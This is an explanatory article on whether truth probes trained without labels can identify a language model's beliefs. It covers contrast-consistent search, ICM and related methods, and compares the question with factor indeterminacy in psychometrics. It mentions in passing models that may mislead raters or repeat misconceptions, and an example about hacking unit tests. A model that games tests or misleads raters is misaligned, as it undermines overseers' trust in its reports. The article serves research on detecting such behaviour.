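# Factor indeterminacy and whether truth probes trained without labels can identify what a model believes

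## What does a truth probe trained without labels do, and what is a latent factor?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and outputs a score meant to indicate whether a statement is true. Researchers usually train one on statements they have already marked true or false. Some methods instead search the model, without labels, for a feature that behaves as truth should, for instance by taking opposite values for a statement and its negation. That feature may be the model's belief or only something that behaves like it. Deciding which requires inferring an unobserved quantity from observed ones. Psychologists who study mental tests have worked on such inferences since the early twentieth century, and their branch of statistics, psychometrics, has exact terms for what data can and cannot establish.

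"Belief" here means the model's own estimate of whether a statement is true, not what the model writes or what it represents other people as thinking. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has any one thing that fits this description.

### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. For the text "Are cats mammals? Yes", the activation at the final token depends on the whole text, so it may carry information about cats, the form of the question, the word "Yes", and perhaps whether the answer is right.

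A linear probe turns such a vector into one number by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the products. The weights form a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far a given activation lies along it. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes probes as linear models on top of frozen representations, meaning that probing leaves the model itself unchanged, and lists syntax, factual knowledge and sentiment among the properties that researchers have recovered with them. The success of such simple tools motivates the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts approximately as directions. If truth is one of those concepts, training a truth probe only requires finding the right direction.

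Training a probe on labelled statements is routine statistics. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) made the case for doing without labels by pointing out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Labels from the same people would pass on the same errors. More recently, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) noted that developers want truthful output on tasks beyond human capability, where nobody can supply reliable labels. A more basic advantage, mentioned in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025), is that a probe trained without labels does not presuppose that the model's verdicts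 agree with human ones.

Instead of labels, the probe uses a relation between texts. Suppose the question "Are cats mammals?" is completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". Someone who knows nothing about cats can still tell that one of the resulting texts is true and the other is false. Two such texts form a contrast pair. The training set consists entirely of a few hundred contrast pairs, built from questions whose answers nobody has looked up.

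### Contrast-consistent search

The method that Burns and colleagues built on these pairs is contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It begins with a correction. The two halves of a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, and the last word leaves a strong mark on the activation. A search for opposite scores would simply land on "Yes" versus "No". So CCS computes the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same separately for the "No" texts:

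$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $x_i^+$ is question $i$ completed with "Yes", $x_i^-$ is the same question completed with "No", $\phi$ is the activation, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two means. (In practice the method also rescales the activations, which matters less.)

In a toy case, each activation has only two numbers. The first is 5 for texts ending in "Yes" and −5 for texts ending in "No", and the second is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half the questions have the answer yes, the means of the "Yes" and "No" texts are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting each group's mean from its texts sets the first number to zero and leaves only truth. If nine questions in ten have the answer yes, the means become (5, 0.8) and (−5, −0.8). Subtracting them then removes most of the truth signal from questions whose answer is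 yes, shrinking it from ±1 to ±0.2. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires knowing the answers. Canavan and colleagues list imbalance as one of the conditions under which no technique they tested was reliable.

Next comes the probe itself, a direction $\theta$ and an offset $b$, followed by a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

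CCS treats $p(x)$ as the probability that the text $x$ is true. It then looks for the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise a sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs. The consistency loss expresses the rule that a statement and its negation have probabilities summing to one:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2$$

The confidence loss pushes the lower of the two scores towards zero:

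$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\,\}^2$$

Neither the consistency loss nor the confidence loss works alone, because a useless probe can minimise either one. A probe whose weights are all zero gives every text a score of 0.5, which minimises the consistency loss. A probe with a large negative offset gives every text a score near 0, which satisfies the confidence loss because only one text in each pair has to score low. The sum of the two losses penalises both probes, as some sample scores show.

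| Score of "Yes" half | Score of "No" half | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The fitting starts from a random direction and adjusts it step by step to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a new question, the fitted probe scores both completions. The score of the "Yes" half and one minus the score of the "No" half both estimate the probability of yes, and since they seldom agree exactly, CCS averages them:

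$$\tilde p(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\big)$$

CCS sorts the questions into two groups but does not determine which group is the yes group. Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every score $p$ into $1-p$, and for consistent scores this leaves the loss unchanged. The last two rows of the table, for example, have the same loss, but if we read a result above 0.5 as yes, the answer to whether cats are mammals is yes in one row and no in the other.

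Burns and colleagues chose between the two readings by checking both against the true answers and reporting the better one. This uses only one bit of outside information per test set, but it means that no result can fall below 50 percent, and a probe that is wrong on 70 percent of questions is scored as right on 70 percent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also reports the better of the two readings, and Canavan and colleagues pick whichever sign ranks true statements above false ones more often. An appendix to the 2022 paper sketches a way to find the sign without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction must be false, and the group it falls into is the false one. This works only if the model computes the truth of conjunctions and the two groups really are truth and falsehood.

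The confidence loss can contribute more to a probe's accuracy than the derivation suggests. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on each loss alone, using activations from Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from 2023, and five datasets on which CCS does well. Their confidence loss was slightly different, since it rewards scores near 1 as well as scores near 0. The full method averaged between 87 and 100 percent accuracy across those datasets, compared with 81 to 100 percent for confidence alone and 60 to 70 percent for consistency alone. Blocking the everything-is-0.5 solution by other means did not help. The consistency loss therefore contributed rather little, even though it states the logical rule, and most of the accuracy came from the confidence loss, which looks like a technical patch. Part of the explanation may be that their probe has no offset $b$, so on centred activations it could not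 have scored every text near 0. Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that the confidence loss favours directions along which the activations vary a great deal, and in contrast pairs the feature that flips between the two halves is often one of these.

### Taking the top principal component

Burns and colleagues also tested a method that drops the losses and relies on variance instead. For each pair, they subtracted the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation. This cancels out what the two activations share, such as cats and the form of the question. The remaining difference should mostly concern truth, and should point in opposite directions for questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no. They then found the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component, and divided the questions by whether their differences fall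 above or below zero on it. The method uses logic only to construct the pairs. It scored 70.1 percent on average, compared with 71.2 for CCS, and the sign of its direction is just as arbitrary.

Using the top component also fails more easily. Schouten and Bloem compared the two methods on nine datasets. On activations from the answer word, the top component was mostly about as accurate as CCS. On activations from the full stop after it, the top component's accuracy fell to 51 percent on statements about which country a city lies in, against a median of 98 percent for CCS, and it did about as badly on two other datasets. The second component scored 97 percent on the city statements, so the differences did contain a direction that separated true from false, but they varied more along another direction.

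### The results of 2022

The original evaluation covered six models that are small by present standards (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) and ten datasets recast as two-way questions about, for example, the sentiment of a film review, the topic of a news item or the likelier ending of a story. The main comparison was with calibrated zero-shot answering, which uses the probabilities the model gives to the two answers and shifts the threshold so that half the answers fall on each side. Burns and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe with labels as an upper reference point. They left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

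CCS reached 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for calibrated zero-shot answering and 83.7 percent for the probe with labels. Its accuracy also varied about half as much across prompt phrasings as that of zero-shot answering. More than half of the four-point lead over zero-shot answering came from T5, where CCS gained almost 13 points. On RoBERTa, CCS did about 2 points worse. The more surprising result at the time was probably that a search through unlabelled activations beat chance by so much.

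For finding beliefs, the interesting test is one where the model's answers might differ from its knowledge. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a prefix of questions and absurd answers (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955), hoping that the model would imitate the errors while still "knowing" better. With the prefix, UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

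The evidence that a model keeps its knowledge when its output is false is weaker than these figures suggest. UnifiedQA was the only model whose answers became significantly less accurate. According to a footnote, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the false prefix may have hurt accuracy because it was unusual rather than because its answers were false. The result for CCS also depended on which activations it used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The figures above for CCS come from the encoder. With activations from the decoder, the accuracy of CCS dropped from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, much as the accuracy of the answers had.

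Burns and colleagues got a cleaner result from DeBERTa without the extra training used in the main comparison. They placed the candidate answer in the middle of the prompt, so the model's output at the last token should have contained little information about it. CCS still reached 93.7 percent accuracy on Amazon reviews, against 71.6 percent for a method that used the outputs. So CCS can find something that the outputs do not show. The argument that this is belief rests on the openly stated premise that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. Other features can satisfy the same constraints, so the strength of the argument depends on how few do. Burns and colleagues add two conditions, that the model can judge the input and that it does so while processing it. They say it is unclear when these conditions hold, and they did not test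 models that lie.

CCS has since fallen behind as a way of getting right answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compares it with a newer label-free method, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The newer method scored 77 percent on school mathematics problems, where CCS scored 67, and 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where CCS scored 63. Researchers still use CCS to study what happens inside models. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) interprets the CCS score as the model's "internal estimate" of the truth of a proposition. High accuracy alone does not establish that the score measures this.

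### Common factors in mental tests

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure intelligence. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolboys' standing in four subjects with their ability to tell two nearly equal tones apart. Among the boys who took music lessons, pitch discrimination correlated 0.66 with Classics, 0.65 with French, 0.54 with English and 0.45 with Mathematics. The four subjects also correlated with one another, and these correlations followed the same order, from Classics at the top to Mathematics at the bottom. Spearman concluded that a single common function enters into all these activities in different amounts and produces the correlations between them. He could use the correlations to work out how much the activities share, but he left identifying the common function as "a later and very different task".

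The modern form of the idea is the common factor model. In the notation of Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, it is

$$y = Fx + e$$

Here $y$ is the list of a person's observed test scores, and $x$ is a shorter list of common factors, unobserved variables introduced to explain why the scores correlate. The table $F$ contains the loadings, which are the weights of each factor in each test score. The remainder $e$ is the part of each score that the common factors don't explain, such as luck on the day or a skill that no other test uses. The model assumes that these remainders are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, so the factors must account for all the correlation between tests.

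Steiger illustrates the requirement with house fires. Fires that draw more fire trucks also do more damage, but the trucks don't cause the damage. Both depend on the size of the fire, and among fires of the same size the correlation vanishes. *Data Integration Methods for Phenotype Harmonization in Multi-Cohort Genome-Wide Association Studies* gives the example of a questionnaire on aggression. Among equally aggressive people, one answer should not help predict another. Anyone can measure the size of a fire, but aggression and intelligence are known only through their supposed effects. The claim that the factor causes the scores is also part of the hypothesis, and *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* warns against taking an arrow in a diagram as proof of causal direction.

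The model is meant to provide loadings and factor scores. The loadings show how much each test depends on the factor. For example, a vocabulary test might depend on it heavily and a test of reaction time hardly at all. The factor scores, which are the values of $x$, would rate each test taker on the underlying ability.

A quantity is identified if the assumptions, together with unlimited data of the given kind, fix it uniquely. Suppose that one factor underlies three tests, with loadings 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and that the factor and the scores all have variance one. The model then implies that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst who sees only these correlations can recover the loadings. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 is 0.81, the square of the first loading. With only the first two tests, the analyst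 knows only that the two loadings multiply to 0.72, which is true of 0.9 and 0.8 but also of 0.96 and 0.75. Testing more people would give a more precise estimate of the correlation but wouldn't show which pair is correct.

Three tests still don't determine the sign of the loadings. Loadings of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7 imply the same correlations as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the factor then measures dullness. Analysts choose the positive loadings because they already know that able pupils get better marks, much as a CCS user chooses the sign using known answers. Steiger shows that even fixing the loadings does not make the factor itself unique.

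A component is any weighted sum of the observed scores, such as a pupil's average mark or a principal component, so anyone who has the scores can compute it exactly. The scores don't fully determine a common factor, however, so we can only estimate it.

### Abilities and beliefs

The two subjects line up fairly closely.

| | Mental testing | Truth probing |
|---|---|---|
| One case | a person | a text, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" |
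| What researchers observe | scores on several tests | the entries of the activation |
| What they want to infer | ability | the model's belief about the text |
| How the one enters the other | loadings | how much each entry shifts with the belief |
| What they can compute | a weighted sum of scores | the probe's score before squeezing, a weighted sum of entries |

The analogy between these probes and factor analysis is imperfect. Factor analysis works from the correlations among tests, and the principal-component probe is similar, but CCS also imposes a rule about how two related texts should score. Psychologists have no close equivalent, because people don't come in pairs where one must have an ability and the other must lack it. Probe researchers can also write as many new texts as they like and record every activation exactly.

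Both fields have tested their methods on cases where the hidden quantity was known. Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at a target of numbered bands, each aiming at a set series of numbers. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52. After he corrected for the scatter in each person's shots, the estimated correlation between the series they aimed at was 1.00, which was correct, since both had aimed at the same series. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on questions with known answers. Such a success shows that a method can work, but in a new case one still needs to know that nothing else would have produced the same data. In the terms of the factor model, the consistency constraints identify a model's belief, up to its sign, only if no other feature would satisfy them equally well on every contrast pair that anyone could write.

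## Which features besides belief satisfy the consistency constraints?

CCS requires the two halves of a contrast pair to get opposite scores, and those scores to lie near 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues thought that few features in a language model besides truth would meet both requirements. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every possible way of sorting the questions into two groups meets them. Most of these groupings are harmless because no model would represent them. The important issues are how many groupings remain when the probe must be linear and work on new questions, and whether stricter requirements would exclude those.

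### The two theorems

For the first theorem, let $h$ be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might give the correct answer, but it might also record whether the question has an even number of letters, or the results of a series of coin tosses. Build a probe from it by setting

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The consistency loss is then $[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))]^2 = 0$. The confidence loss is zero too, because one of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - h(q_i)$ is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe does better. The averaged score $\tfrac12(p(x_i^+) + 1 - p(x_i^-))$ works out to $h(q_i)$, so the probe answers every question exactly as $h$ dictates. (A real CCS probe ends in the function $\sigma$, which never quite reaches 0 or 1, so its loss can approach zero without getting there.)

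The score in this proof combines $h$ with the final word. It equals $h$ for texts ending in "Yes" and the reverse of $h$ for texts ending in "No". A score that tracked only $h$, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, would break the consistency rule because $h$ is the same for both halves of a pair. The combined feature is contrived for letter counts but natural for some other choices of $h$. For example, if $h$ is whether Alice said "Yes" earlier in the prompt, the combined feature is whether the answer agrees with Alice, which flips between the two halves of every pair, just as truth does.

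The second theorem starts from a probe that someone has already fitted, perhaps with a loss well above zero, and turns it into a probe for any other classifier $g$ with the same loss. Where the fitted probe already agrees with $g$, leave its scores alone. Where it disagrees, replace $p$ by $1-p$ in both halves of the pair. The consistency loss for such a pair becomes

$$\big[(1 - p(x^+)) - p(x^-)\big]^2 = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2$$

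which is what it was before. The averaged score goes from $\tilde p$ to $1 - \tilde p$, so the answer flips and now agrees with $g$. (A score of exactly 0.5 is a trivial exception.)

The original confidence loss spoils the argument slightly. Take a pair with scores 0.90 and 0.20, for which the two losses are 0.01 and 0.04. After the flip the scores are 0.10 and 0.80, and the losses are 0.01 and 0.01. The total has fallen because the original confidence loss only looks for scores near 0 and ignores scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version, both in the theorem and in their experiments:

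$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{\,p(x^+),\; p(x^-),\; 1-p(x^+),\; 1-p(x^-)\,\}^2$$

Flipping only reorders the four numbers in the braces, so the minimum stays the same. The change is also reasonable in its own right, because under the original loss a probe forced to give every text the same score would do best at 0.4, for no reason related to truth. The theorem still holds exactly under the original loss for probes whose paired scores sum to one.

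The second theorem covers probes with nonzero loss, which the first leaves open and which include every fitted probe. For any probe for belief, some probe for coin tosses achieves the same loss, so belief cannot be identified by a lower loss than its rivals can reach.

Both proofs allow the probe to be any function from texts to scores. Farquhar and colleagues say they have not shown that the kind of probe CCS uses can express these functions, or that training would find them. A linear probe might not be flexible enough to match a series of coin tosses.

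### What a linear probe can fit

On a training set of ordinary size, it often has enough. Suppose there are $n$ contrast pairs and each activation has $d$ numbers. Write $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the activations of the "Yes" half and the "No" half of pair $i$, after CCS has subtracted the two group means. The subtraction forces two relations:

$$u_1 + \dots + u_n = 0, \qquad v_1 + \dots + v_n = 0$$

Assume that the activations are in general position, meaning here that they satisfy no other linear relation. The $2n$ vectors then span $2n-2$ dimensions, so $d$ must be at least $2n-2$.

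Under that assumption, some direction $\theta$ gives the vectors any projections we choose, provided that the projections obey the same two relations. Those of the "Yes" halves must sum to zero, and so must those of the "No" halves. Now pick any labelling that marks $k$ questions yes and $n-k$ questions no, with at least one of each. Set the offset $b$ to zero and ask for

$$\theta^\top u_i = \begin{cases} M(n-k) & \text{if question } i \text{ is marked yes} \\ -Mk & \text{if it is marked no} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \theta^\top v_i = -\,\theta^\top u_i$$

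where $M$ is a positive number. The projections of the "Yes" halves sum to $kM(n-k) - (n-k)Mk = 0$, as they must, and those of the "No" halves do too. So the direction exists. As $M$ grows, $\sigma$ pushes the scores towards 1 and 0 in the right places, and the loss goes to zero.

The smallest case has two pairs in two dimensions. After mean subtraction, $u_2 = -u_1$ and $v_2 = -v_1$. If $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_1 = (0, 1)$, the direction $(5, -5)$ marks the first question yes and the second no, with scores of 0.993 and 0.007. The direction $(-5, 5)$ reverses both answers and satisfies the constraints equally well.

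When the probe is linear, the mean subtraction rules out only the two constant labellings, all yes and all no. To mark every question yes, the probe would need a large positive score for every "Yes" half and a large negative score for every "No" half, before the scores are squeezed into probabilities. But the projections in each group average to zero, so both groups must have the same average score, $b$. A constant labelling depends only on the final word, which is the feature the mean subtraction was designed to remove.

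GPT-J, one of the models in the 2022 evaluation, has activations of 4,096 numbers. For most datasets, Burns and colleagues took 1,000 questions and trained on 60 percent of them, which gives 600 pairs. $2n - 2$ is then 1,198, far below 4,096, so a linear probe can fit any of the $2^{600} - 2$ non-constant labellings with loss arbitrarily close to zero. For a model of this width, such a fit is guaranteed for up to 2,049 pairs.

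This argument doesn't cover every setting. The encoder of T5 has only 1,024 numbers per activation, which is enough for 513 pairs. In their main runs, Burns and colleagues pooled about nine phrasings of each question, giving some 5,400 pairs, which exceeds the limit for all their models. Exceeding the limit does not rule out any particular labelling, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the other hand, assuming general position can overstate which labellings are reachable in practice. Activations of similar texts resemble one another, so some labellings would need enormous weights, and a training run of limited length might never reach them.

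### Fitting the training pairs and answering new ones

A probe that fits coin tosses on 600 training pairs can't predict the toss for a new pair better than chance. Its direction was chosen to match the tosses on the training pairs, and a new activation's projection has no connection to a new toss. The probe's scores on new pairs will often be inconsistent or close to 0.5, which a researcher can detect without labels by computing the CCS loss on held-out pairs.

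Results from the 2022 paper suggest that CCS does not usually end up with such a labelling. Burns and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. A probe trained only on the sentiment of Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent across datasets, 0.6 points more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had fitted an accidental pattern in the Amazon pairs would be very unlikely to work on questions about story endings or news topics. CCS also often did well when trained on very few pairs, which a vast number of other labellings would have fitted just as well. Something besides the loss must therefore have favoured truth, or a feature close to it.

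Identification concerns what could be determined with unlimited data, and enough pairs would rule out the coin tosses. The remaining features are those that the model computes, that appear along some direction in its activations, and that flip between the two halves of almost any pair. These are much rarer than arbitrary functions, and the claim that CCS finds belief has to depend on how rare they are.

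Farquhar and colleagues expect many features besides belief to satisfy the consistency constraints. Representing what different political groups, cultures, believers in various superstitions and famous people think would help a model trained on internet text predict what they write. People who think a statement is true normally think its negation is false, so a feature for a person's opinion flips under negation as reliably as belief does. Burns had suggested in a separate piece that there might be few enough truth-like features to list them all and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues reply that language models can represent a great many features, and they see no reason why those for other people's beliefs should be few. They base this argument on what would be useful to a model and do not count the features. Their experiments show that CCS can find a feature that follows a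 character's stated opinion, at least when the prompt makes that opinion prominent.

### Adding "and" and "or"

Consistency under negation is the weakest logical constraint on the score. A stricter test could also require, for example, that the score treat "A and B" as true exactly when it treats both A and B as true.

The statements "cats are mammals" (A), "the 1992 Olympics took place in Barcelona" (B) and "San Francisco gets less rain than Boston" (C) are logically independent, so each of the $2^3 = 8$ combinations of true and false is possible. Apart from its wording, any proposition built from them with "not", "and" and "or" is determined by which of the 8 combinations make it true, so there are $2^8 = 256$ propositions. They form 128 pairs of a proposition and its negation. The negation rule requires exactly one member of each pair to be true but doesn't restrict which one, so it allows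 $2^{128}$ labellings, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

If the labels must also respect "and" and "or", only 8 labellings are left. The proof takes four steps.

1. "A or not A" must be true, because one of its parts is true by the negation rule. So the contradiction "A and not A" must be false.
2. Consider the eight complete descriptions, such as "A and B and not C". Joined by "or", they cover every possibility, so the whole is equivalent to "A or not A" and is true. At least one description must therefore be true.
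3. Any two different descriptions contradict each other. If both were true, their conjunction would be true as well, which the first step forbids. So exactly one description is true.
4. Every proposition is equivalent to some of the descriptions joined by "or" (or, if it is a contradiction, to none). It is true if the one true description is among them and false otherwise, which leaves no choice.

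Choosing one of the eight descriptions means choosing truth values for A, B and C, so the new rules reduce the number of free yes-or-no choices in a labelling from 128 to three. By the same argument, the rules leave $2^m$ of the $2^{2^{2^m - 1}}$ labellings for $m$ independent statements.

The new rules also determine the sign, which the negation rule alone does not. The table shows some of the labels for a correct view of the three facts, for the view of a character who is wrong only about the Olympics, and for the correct view with every label reversed.

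| Proposition | Correct view | Character wrong about B | Correct view, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false |
| B | true | false | false |
| not B | false | true | true |
| A and B | true | false | false |
| A or B | true | true | false |
| A and not B | false | true | true |

In the last column, "A and not B" is true although A is false, so the reversed labelling breaks the rule for "and". Reversing any coherent labelling breaks this rule, because it makes the contradiction "A and not A" true. Burns and colleagues sketched a method for finding the sign that relies on this principle. The reversed labels would be coherent if "and" meant "or" and "or" meant "and", so the researcher must know what the two words mean to tell which labelling is right.

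The character's column satisfies every consistency constraint. Someone who places the 1992 Olympics elsewhere and reasons correctly from there has one of the eight coherent labellings, as does anyone who doesn't contradict themselves, however many facts they get wrong. Links of meaning between real statements would rule out some labellings. For example, if the Olympics took place in Barcelona, they took place in Spain. But this rules out only the labellings that accept the first statement and deny the second. If scores are probabilities instead of firm labels, even more of them satisfy the constraints, because every weighted average of the eight labellings obeys the laws of probability. Farquhar and colleagues speculated that methods with further consistency rules would still pick up the beliefs of simulated agents. The three-statement case makes this a small theorem for agents who reason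 consistently.

Stricter consistency rules can also exclude the feature that represents the model's belief. They help only if the model computes the truth of compound statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests whether truth probes trained on simple statements carry over to conjunctions and disjunctions. According to the paper, the model must judge both parts, work out what the connective means and apply it. A model that often fails at this will have beliefs that break the rule for "and". A search that requires features to satisfy this rule might then reject the model's belief and select another feature that follows the rule more closely.

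### Exactly one right answer

*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds rules to CCS to pick the best of several worked solutions to a problem without labels. The method appends either "This is a true answer." or "This is a false answer." to each solution and trains a small neural network on the resulting activations. Besides following the negation rule, the network must give equal scores to solutions that reach the same final answer and accept exactly one final answer per problem.

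With the model Mistral-7B, the method solved 53.1 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Taking the most common answer solved 43.8 percent, and the same network trained with labels solved 61.2 percent. The average gain over taking the most common answer was smaller across all models and tasks in the main comparison, at 3.3 points.

Wang and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time. Removing the rule that exactly one answer is right lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 50.0 percent when the method added up the scores of all solutions that agree. When it instead chose the answer with the single best-scoring solution, removing the rule lowered accuracy from 50.4 to 38.1 percent. The network had drifted towards accepting every text that ends in "This is a true answer." and rejecting every text that ends in the other sentence. This is the same constant labelling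 that CCS avoids by subtracting the means. Removing the rule that solutions with the same answer get the same score made little difference when scores were added up. They point out that this rule is doubtful, because a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

When there are three or more candidate answers, the exactly-one rule also fixes the sign, since reversed labels would accept all the answers but one. With four candidates, the rule still permits four labellings of each problem, so "the answer a careless pupil would give" meets the constraints as well as "the correct answer" does. The rule is also false when none of the candidates is correct. Wang and colleagues found the correct answer among ten solutions from Qwen-2.5, a stronger model, for 91 percent of GSM8K problems.

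### Labels that predict one another

The newer label-free method that outscored CCS is called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It does not read activations at all, and its main constraint is that a pretrained model should be able to predict the labels from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives every candidate set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

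Here $\theta$ is the model, not a probe direction. To compute the first term, ICM shows the model all the other examples with their labels and records the probability it assigns to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$. The paper calls the sum over all examples mutual predictability. The second term, $I(D)$, counts pairs of labels that contradict each other under a simple rule, for example that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be right. The weight $\alpha$ is usually between 20 and 50.

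One of the paper's examples uses four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests (rigging the checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Of the 16 possible labellings, four are logically consistent because they accept exactly one statement from each opposed pair. Mutual predictability favours two of these, the one that sides with honesty and correct code and the one that sides with lying and hacking, because each follows a single idea. The first is more likely than the second because of what the model has learned about the word "harmless". ICM therefore gets the sign from the meaning of a word in the prompt, while CCS has no information that would determine it.

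No one can try every labelling of a large dataset, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example, labelled or not, and give it the label that the model finds likeliest in view of the current labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent ways of relabelling the two and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the loss and as the search goes on.
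5. Return to step 2.

The search occasionally accepts a worse set of labels, which lets it recover from poor early guesses. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. The search takes about two to four steps per example.

The paper then trained Llama models on the labels that ICM had found, and compared them with models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Source of outside labels |
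|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions in GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | answer key |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | answer key |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | one human rater per item |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | authors' own statements |

On the blog posts, human annotators scored only 60 percent. The same approach supplied the training signal for a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

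Mutual predictability probably accounts for most of ICM's success. Removing the logical rules made little difference on TruthfulQA, but it ruined the results on Alpaca, because the search almost always ended by giving every example the same label, which is a very predictable pattern. Another test added random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as ICM's. Models given these labels did worse than models given ICM's, so ICM's mistakes seem to follow a pattern that is natural for the model. They may be cases where the model's concept of a correct answer differs from the answer key, but they might equally reflect some other concept that mostly coincides with correctness.

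ICM finds only ideas that the model already connects with the task. To demonstrate this, the researchers invented a reader who prefers whichever of two poems mentions the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, as expected. They conclude that the method cannot elicit a concept that is not "salient" to the pretrained model. Salience here involves more than how strongly a feature shows in the activations, because "mentions the sun" is an easy pattern to follow but the model has no reason to judge poems by it.

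The paper presents mutual predictability as an answer to the objection of Farquhar and colleagues that many features satisfy logical rules, and it does answer part of that objection. Coin tosses fail, since nobody can guess one toss from the others. But an opinionated character does well, because a reader who knows twenty of the character's opinions can easily guess the twenty-first. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses this property by applying ICM to the views of people in different countries, as recorded in the survey collection GlobalOpinionQA. Llama-3.1-70B matched the survey answers 71.7 percent of the time when given ICM's labels as examples, and 71.2 percent when the examples carried the real answers. The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made the results for Brazil worse. However, the labels for Turkey and those for Jordan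 both helped a great deal, and a single model can hardly hold both sets of opinions as its own. These opinions are mostly attitudes, and facts may behave differently, but the formula for $U$ does not distinguish the two.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why such methods raise accuracy. Their measure, coherence, is the log-probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set of answers. A more coherent set takes fewer bits to encode using the model. ICM's sum scores each label given all the others, whereas coherence scores each label given only those before it. In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70 percent are spread evenly over four combinations of other sauces. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries.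 But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, because each of the other combinations has only 17.5 percent.

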